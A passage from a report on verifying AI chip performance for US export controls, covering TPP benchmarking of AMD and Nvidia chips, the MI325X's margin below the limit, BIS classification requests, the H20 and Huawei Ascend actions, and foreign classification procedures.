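3. **Issue many independent multiplications on every unit.** If each one needed the previous result, the program would measure delay instead of throughput.
4. **Warm up the chip, then time many repetitions.** The operations per second are the number of operations divided by the time.
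5. **Repeat for the other formats.** The highest product of speed and bit length is the measured equivalent of TPP.

A simpler test is to multiply two large matrices using the chip maker's software library. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK operations, or about 1.1 trillion when all three dimensions are 8,192. The AMD chip in the next example completed that multiplication in roughly two milliseconds with 16-bit numbers.

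Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*, ran both kinds of test on the MI300A, a relative of the MI325X that also contains conventional processor cores. In Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, the same researchers had tested Nvidia's B200. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an independent result for AMD's MI300X. All speeds in the table are in trillions of dense 16-bit operations per second:

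| Chip and test | Peak | Measured | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X, independent benchmark | 1,307 | About 620 | 47% |
| MI300A, library | 981 | 566 | 58% |
| MI300A, microbenchmark | 981 | 822 | 84% |
| B200, microbenchmark | About 2,000 | 1,930 | 96.5% |

The AMD peaks are AMD's own figures, but the researchers calculated the B200's peak from its number of processor blocks, operations per cycle and clock speed. Nvidia's figures imply a higher peak of about 2,250, which would reduce the share to 86%. The B200 results also call for caution because the paper's figures for the H200, its comparison chip, are well above that chip's stated dense peak. A laboratory that made such an error could reject a chip within the limit.

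In the B200 measurements, the number format made little difference to TPP. The chip was four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but both results give a TPP of about 30,800. The highest value, about 31,400, came from 8-bit whole numbers. A laboratory that tested only one format would have come close to that value, but it couldn't assume the same of an unfamiliar chip.

AMD doesn't expect customers to reach its stated peak. *Posts by Evan Masters*, on the company's blog, distinguishes this peak from two measured speeds: the highest a chip can sustain after testers try many matrix sizes, and the typical speed on a fixed set of sizes. The MI300X result in the table would give a TPP of about 9,900, less than half the 20,900 calculated from the stated peak.

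### Why a low reading proves little

Like an integrator that tests samples, a laboratory can disprove a designer's performance figure by measuring a chip running faster than that figure, but it can't confirm the figure from a slower result.

The MI300A's microbenchmark speed was 16% below the stated peak because the chip ran below its maximum clock of 2.1 GHz. When Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran corrected for the actual clock, the result matched the datasheet to within 0.02%. The tests ran under a power limit, and chips often slow down to stay within such limits.

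The MI300A's speed even depended on the numbers in the matrices. It ran up to 44.5% faster when they were all zeros, probably because multiplying zeros uses less power. One version of a microbenchmark ran more than 40% faster than another because the compiler had handled the same instructions differently. Two supposedly identical MI300A chips differed in speed by up to 4%.

Results from separate research groups can differ even more. *GPU-Portable Real-Space Density Functional Theory Implementation on Unified-Memory Architectures* (2025) reports about 86% of theoretical peak for matrix multiplication on an MI300A, apparently with 64-bit numbers. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's best 64-bit result for the same chip model was 57%. Both results could be correct, since the groups may have used different settings, software and matrix sizes.

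A laboratory can remove many of these effects by measuring operations per clock cycle instead of per second. It can then calculate the peak:

Peak = operations per cycle per unit × active units × maximum clock

For the MI300A, 2,048 operations per cycle × 228 compute units × 2.1 billion cycles per second gives 980.6 trillion operations per second, which matches AMD's figure. This method comes much closer to BIS's "maximum value theoretically possible" than a speed test does, because heat and power limits do not lower the calculated result.

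But a tester still needs a figure for the maximum clock. One of AMD's performance analysis tools calculates peaks from the maximum clock that AMD's own software reports, according to the tool's documentation, *System Speed-of-Light*. On the older MI250X, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that the driver, the software that controls the chip, did not show a drop in the clock, so they had to measure it on the chip itself. That method shows how fast the chip is running, but not whether different software would let it run faster.

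Disabled units create a similar problem. Each of the MI300A's six computing dies has 40 units, of which 38 are active. The laboratory can count the active ones, but it needs other evidence to know whether the remaining two are permanently disabled. A physical change to the chip is stronger evidence of this than a software setting.

A laboratory can measure a chip's performance correctly, but the result may become outdated if a new driver removes a software limit. In 2021, Nvidia sold a graphics card with a software limit that slowed cryptocurrency mining, then released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit in some configurations.

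These problems are worst for an unfamiliar chip. Independent programmers have spent years learning to get the most out of Nvidia's products, so a laboratory has plenty of software that the company didn't write. With a new design, the laboratory may have only the designer's compiler and instructions.

### The MI325X's narrow margin

The H200 needs no great precision. Its TPP is about 15,830, so the laboratory would have to overlook almost a third of extra performance for the chip to break the limit of 21,000. The MI325X is a much closer case. AMD's *Instinct MI325X datasheet* gives a peak of 1,307.4 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second:

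- **TPP:** 1,307.4 × 16 = 20,918
- **Distance from the limit:** 21,000 − 20,918 = 82, or about 0.4%

The datasheet's 8-bit figure gives practically the same TPP. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* explains that the company calculated its peaks, so neither figure comes from a speed test. The inputs are 304 active units, 2,048 operations per unit per cycle and a maximum clock of 2.1 GHz.

The chip has 320 units in all. At 2.100 GHz, it would stay just under the limit with 305 units active, but 306 would put it over, with a TPP of about 21,057. With 304 units active, raising the clock by about 8 MHz, to 2.108 GHz, would also put it over.

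With a margin this small, an ordinary speed test can't show whether the MI325X passes. The 4% variation between two MI300A chips is ten times the margin, and a real program would probably fall so far short of the peak that the MI325X would appear to pass easily. Counting operations per cycle is precise enough, but the result depends on which clock speed counts as the maximum. The laboratory could confirm that the chip has 304 active units and stays at or below 2.1 GHz with the software supplied. It would need AMD's help, or a close study of the chip's controls, to confirm that nothing could raise either number.

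AMD has no obvious reason to hide a higher clock speed. The margin matters more for anyone using the same test near the 4,800 threshold, where a designer may have a reason to understate performance.

### Design review, packaging inspection and teardown

A test on finished chips comes too late for the foundry. Other checks could take place earlier or need less help from the designer:

| Check | When it happens | Access it needs | Likely cost |
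|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Before production | The designer's source files, clock limits and plans for disabled units | High, with weeks or months of specialist work on each design |
| Inspection at packaging | After the wafers arrive, before finished chips leave | The packaging plant, its records and its test equipment | Low for each chip, but inspectors have to cover many plants |
| Laboratory test | Before export | Working samples and software | Moderate for each model, plus repeated tests of later shipments |
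| Teardown | Usually after sale | A finished product | High for each model, and it destroys the sample |

In a confidential design review, specialists would examine the code in which engineers describe a chip's circuits before software turns it into a layout. The multipliers and number formats are far easier to identify in this code than in the layout. The reviewers could therefore calculate how much the chip could do with every unit active, an upper bound that is hard to get from speed tests. They would also need to check that the foundry's layout came from the code they had reviewed, and standard design tools can help with that.

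Designers would worry about their secrets, but makers of chips for bank cards and passports already let licensed laboratories study confidential design documents to certify the chips. Reviewers of AI chips could work at the designer's offices and take no files away. BIS doesn't require such reviews, though it reserves the right to check statements in H200-type applications by "any methods it deems appropriate". The main drawbacks are the time each review takes and the shortage of qualified reviewers who don't work for a competitor.

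An inspector at a packaging plant would see what goes into each package, including the number of dies and any HBM. Packaging companies already test chips individually, so the inspector could also compare the test speeds and the number of active units with the designer's statement. The inspection would reveal a customer combining modest dies into a powerful package, but it wouldn't expose a false figure that the designer had also built into the test program. If the plant is abroad, the inspector may need permission from the local government as well as the company.

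A teardown needs no cooperation from the designer, as TechInsights showed when it found TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors. A teardown can reveal the die area, the manufacturing process and the repeated blocks of circuits, but the speed is partly an estimate. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) assigns an uncertainty of ±6% to one estimate based on a teardown, apparently of a Huawei chip. That gives a range of 353 to 399 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of about 5,650 to 6,380.

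An error of that size would make the estimate useless for the MI325X, but here the whole range is above 4,800. A teardown can therefore show that a designer's claim was far too low. The greatest weakness of a teardown is timing, as the Huawei case showed. If a company orders custom chips only for its own data centres, an outside laboratory may never get one to take apart.

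## Asking a government to classify the chip

A laboratory needs a finished chip to test, but a foundry has to decide whether it may ship the wafers before there is one. The last option BIS gives exporters is to ask it for an official classification. BIS compares the figures in the application with the control list, so a company without those figures can't complete the application.

### Filing a request

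Anyone unsure how the EAR apply to an item can ask BIS, whether or not they designed it. They can submit a classification request to find out which entry describes the item, or request an advisory opinion on other questions, such as whether a sale to a particular customer needs a licence and whether BIS would be likely to grant one.

Companies file classification requests through BIS's online system, SNAP-R, which requires a company identification number and a user account. Each request can cover up to six items. BIS wants "precise technical specifications" or similar documents, the applicant's own proposed ECCN, and an explanation based on the parameters in that entry. For an AI chip, the parameters are TPP and performance density, and the applicant also needs evidence of the intended market if the TPP is below 4,800. BIS replies with an ECCN down to the subparagraph, or with EAR99.

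BIS's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets a time limit of 14 calendar days for classifications. The limit for advisory opinions is 30 days, according to the copy of the same section on CustomsMobile. Actual waits may be longer. FLIR waited about eight months for the ruling on its thermal camera chip, though that ruling also had to settle whether the State Department's rules applied.

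Requesting an advisory opinion about a sale still requires the missing data, because the applicant has to describe the item in enough technical detail for BIS to verify its classification. The applicant also has to provide all available information about the parties and the end use.

### When the applicant doesn't have the figures

In its guidelines on common problems with classification requests, BIS says of missing parameters, "We can not complete the application without this information." It also warns that sales brochures don't replace the parameters, because companies often write brochures for other purposes. This warning is hard to reconcile with BIS's notes to 3A090, in which it assumes that a chip's peak rate is the highest figure in the maker's brochure.

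An applicant that can't propose an ECCN may explain on the form which ambiguities or deficiencies prevented it. This helps when the rule is unclear, for example on whether the base die of an HBM stack counts as a logic die, but not when the applicant doesn't have the chip's clock speed.

BIS classifies only items that are subject to the EAR, and in its guidelines it tells applicants to show why theirs is. A foundry in Taiwan can't use the advanced computing product rule to show this without already knowing the classification it wants to ask about. The regulations are also inconsistent about what the answer means. Under one section, each reply will tell the applicant whether the item is subject to the EAR, but under another, a classification doesn't settle this.

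Since January 2025, a foundry could cite the presumption that its chip is a 3A090.a item as a reason for BIS to accept the request. It's unclear whether a favourable ruling would overcome the presumption, because every route BIS lists for doing so relies on attestations from designers, foundries or packaging companies.

Neither the regulation nor the guidelines mention testing by BIS. Shipping Solutions, which sells export software, lists "a sample if requested" among the things an applicant may have to provide, but the regulation calls only for documents. Officials can question an implausible figure or compare it with public information, but they can't measure a chip that exists only as a layout.

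The best option for a company without the data is probably to persuade the designer to file the classification request. SNAP-R has a field for a third party authorised to receive a copy of the classification, according to FreightWaves' *BIS updates SNAP-R*. A designer could send its confidential figures to BIS and have the ruling copied to its foundry or customer, which would learn the ECCN without seeing the design. This works well if the designer is honest, but a dishonest designer would get an official ruling based on false figures, which may look more convincing than its own datasheet.

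The reseller in California could request a classification on its own if its server contained H100s, because Nvidia's datasheet has most of what BIS needs. But the H100 is so far above the threshold that the reseller hardly needs a ruling. It would need one for an unfamiliar accelerator with no published figures, and it couldn't complete the form without them.

### How far the answer binds

A ruling covers the item as the applicant described it, so it doesn't cover a chip that is faster than described. A change in the rules can also make a correct ruling obsolete, as the 2023 change would have done to a ruling on Nvidia's A800.

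Advisory opinions give even less certainty. BIS can advise that it would probably grant a licence and still refuse one later. It can also change its interpretation of the rules, as it did when its November 2026 rule narrowed its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. Morrison Foerster says BIS also used the new rule to make "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may have to defend business it did before the rule changed.

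A ruling based on accurate figures still settles doubts about what the entry means, and it would be good evidence of care if BIS later questioned a shipment.

### The notice on Nvidia's H20

BIS can restrict a chip without waiting for a classification request. In April 2025, the US government restricted exports of the H20 without changing its classification. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay below the 3A090 thresholds.

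On 9 April, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China or another D:5 country, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock market filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. On 14 April, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

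BIS apparently used an "is informed" letter, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025). In such a letter, BIS privately tells a company that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk, and the company then needs a licence for them. BIS doesn't have to amend the control list or ask for comments first.

The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The notice, as Nvidia described it, contained no evidence of a particular diversion. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had very probably broken the existing supercomputer controls by putting H20s into a site for training a large model. But the institute made that argument six days after the notice, so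 it doesn't show what officials had relied on.

The government didn't need confidential data from Nvidia to write this restriction, because Nvidia advertised the H20's memory bandwidth. The chip can exchange about 4,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, more than the original H100, although its arithmetic is less than a sixth as fast. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal when a trained model generates text, but TPP doesn't include it, so the new test covered a gap in the rules.

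For other companies, however, the private notice made the rules harder to follow. TrendForce (2025) relays reports that Intel told its Chinese clients about a different set of thresholds:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input-output bandwidth
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

The memory threshold is about a third of the H20's bandwidth. Intel may have received a stricter notice than Nvidia, or Nvidia's filing may have summarised a more detailed test. A distributor without a letter had to learn about the thresholds from the news. It also couldn't be sure they applied to it, because an "is informed" letter creates a requirement for the company that receives it.

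The notice led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). The government had become willing to grant licences, but the H20's performance and the 3A090 thresholds had not changed.

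In January 2026 the government also opened the way for the faster H200. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said it was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She didn't explain why, but Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports.

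### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS couldn't expect Huawei to cooperate, but in May 2025 the agency's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that meet the 3A090 parameters and were probably developed or produced in violation of US rules. General Prohibition 10 bans selling, using or servicing an item while knowing of a violation connected with it.

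BIS's argument has three steps:

1. **The chips are probably subject to the EAR.** Their makers probably used American software or technology to design them, or equipment derived from American technology to produce them.
2. **Someone probably needed a licence.** This could have been for sending the design files to the foundry, for sending the chips back to the designer, or because a company on the Entity List took part.
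3. **Anyone who deals with the chips now has reason to know this.** Unless BIS authorised those steps, using or servicing the chips risks a violation.

BIS published no TPP for any of the three chips, no test results and no evidence about a particular shipment. The argument is still strong for the 910B and 910C, given Huawei's own performance figures and the TSMC dies that TechInsights found in both chips. It's more speculative for the 910D. About two weeks earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei was only preparing to test that chip and expected its first samples in late May.

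In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who used to be in charge of export administration at the Commerce Department, compares the guidance to a list of aircraft that BIS began to publish in March 2022. Those aircraft had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of US rules, and publishing the list gave the whole industry the "knowledge" on which liability depends. The evidence was better for the aircraft, because anyone can track a flight, while BIS had to infer how Huawei's chips were made.

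BIS advises companies to confirm with their supplier that the necessary authorisations exist, so a buyer again has to rely on its supplier. A buyer that can't show that BIS authorised production may itself be liable, according to Lichtenbaum, and a datasheet with a low TPP would be a poor defence if BIS has named the chip.

Officials have since told industry groups that the prohibition could cover a company that supplies any part for a server containing one of these chips, or that updates software supporting them. Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis for this "unclear", because a company that sells a part for the server arguably isn't using or servicing the chip. He wants BIS to set out its interpretation and reasoning in an official document.

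The guidance also applies to 3A090 chips that it doesn't name, if a company based in China or another D:5 country developed or produced them. A buyer still has to know the TPP of those chips. Sometimes the designer's advertising is enough to calculate it. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 8,000. If a designer doesn't publish such a figure, its customers may not be able to calculate the TPP.

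As an exception, BIS won't take action against anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out its technical capabilities, including through destructive testing. An independent laboratory can therefore take apart an Ascend processor without first proving that the chip was lawful.

The product rule behind the guidance still applies worldwide, and BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no change to the guidance.

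### Japan, South Korea and Germany

Other governments have the same problem with their own control lists. Their procedures have better paperwork and sometimes include an expert opinion, but their rulings wouldn't bind BIS.

In Japan, the exporter decides whether an item is on the list, under the supervision of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). When the exporter didn't make the item, it normally asks the manufacturer for a classification statement (*gaihi hanteisho*). Companies often attach a standard parameter sheet from CISTEC, a non-profit export-control organisation. The sheet lists the criteria in the relevant entry, and the manufacturer fills in the product's values beside them. METI expects the exporter to check the result, and customs officers may ask to see it.

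A completed sheet lets a Japanese buyer see how the supplier arrived at its classification, which an American buyer who gets only an ECCN can't do. A similar sheet for 3A090 could have separate lines for the number format, the dense rate, whether that rate counts multiply-accumulates or operations, the clock speed and the die area. It would expose most of the factor-of-two mistakes described earlier, though a designer could still lie by entering false figures that are consistent with each other.

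Exporters in South Korea can classify an item themselves and register the result in Yestrade, the government's online system, or ask for an expert classification from KOSTI, a state body under the trade ministry. KOSTI has 15 days to respond, and its rulings are normally valid for two years. Its engineers may notice that a claimed speed doesn't fit a chip's size or memory, which a trading company would probably miss. But they start with the specifications that the applicant sends.

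Germany's export office, BAFA, issues an *Auskunft zur Güterliste*, a technical opinion that an item isn't on the European Union or German control lists. It can also issue a *Nullbescheid*, a formal decision that a particular export needs no licence. This decision takes the recipient and end use into account, so it is useful when there are doubts about the buyer as well as the product. The applicant provides the technical documents for both, and neither is a measurement of the chip's performance.

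| Procedure | Who supplies the data? | Who signs? | Who checks? | Who is liable for the export? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US classification request | The applicant | BIS issues the ruling | BIS, from documents | The exporter |
| Japanese supplier statement | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The exporter, and sometimes METI or customs | The exporter |
| South Korean self-classification | The exporter, often from the manufacturer's documents | The exporter | Usually nobody before export | The exporter |
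| South Korean expert classification | The applicant | KOSTI issues the ruling | KOSTI, from documents | The exporter |
| German technical opinion | The applicant | BAFA issues the opinion | BAFA, from documents | The exporter |

The Japanese system is only a better way to record the designer's figures. The Korean and German procedures, like the American one, add a reviewer who understands the technology and has no stake in the sale. The reviewer should catch honest errors and careless lies, but an exporter that submits false specifications can't expect the ruling to protect it.

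None of these procedures removes the dependence on the designer. Of the government actions described here, only the Ascend list comes close, because buyers can learn from it that three chips are in 3A090, whatever Huawei says. The H20 notice avoided the problem by using published figures. Both methods work for products that a government already knows about, but they would not have helped TSMC with a custom die that only its customer could describe.

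To remove the dependence, a government would have to get the figures from a source other than the exporter's file. It could require designers to submit their source files and clock limits, or it could have a laboratory test samples. It could then publish each model's classification for all later exporters to use.

### Delay, staff and trade secrets

Fourteen days for a ruling is short compared with the several months it takes to make an advanced wafer. Although chip companies would object that government rulings are too slow, a designer could file when it sends its layout to the foundry and have an answer before the first wafers are ready. It is harder to rule on clock speeds and the number of active units, which companies often settle only after testing the first chips. A ruling could set a maximum for each, and the designer would have to return to BIS only to exceed them.

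BIS might take longer than 14 days if requests increased sharply. It processed 3,317 classification requests in one earlier year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. TSMC alone made 11,878 different products in 2024, though most were unrelated to AI. BIS could limit compulsory rulings to large chips from unvetted designers, but those chips take the most work to classify.

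The wait for a classification could grow, as it has for licences. In the year of those 3,317 requests, BIS handled 41,446 licence applications in an average of 26 days. In 2025, according to BIS, it handled about 30,500 in an average of 62 days. That year included a 43-day government shutdown, but the average had been almost as long in 2024.

Staffing is part of the problem. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) calls BIS "chronically understaffed" and describes heavy turnover. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office found BIS hadn't made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, despite its growing workload. BIS officials replied that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning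 beyond the next annual request.

*Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that language models could help BIS classify items and so process licences faster. A model could recalculate TPP from a datasheet and notice a sparse rate where there should be a dense one, but it couldn't supply a clock speed that the applicant had left out. Automation would therefore give officials more time for difficult files without making the information in them more accurate.

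Designers have a stronger trade-secret objection to a design review than to an ordinary request. The TPP, die area and clock speed given in an ordinary request reveal little about how a circuit works, and designers already publish these figures for most of their products. The source files needed for a design review are far more sensitive, though US export law generally keeps the contents of applications confidential.

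Companies may not find that promise fully reassuring. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of BIS-approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Those records covered sales, not circuit designs, but a company deciding how much to tell BIS could reasonably ask who else might eventually read what it submits.
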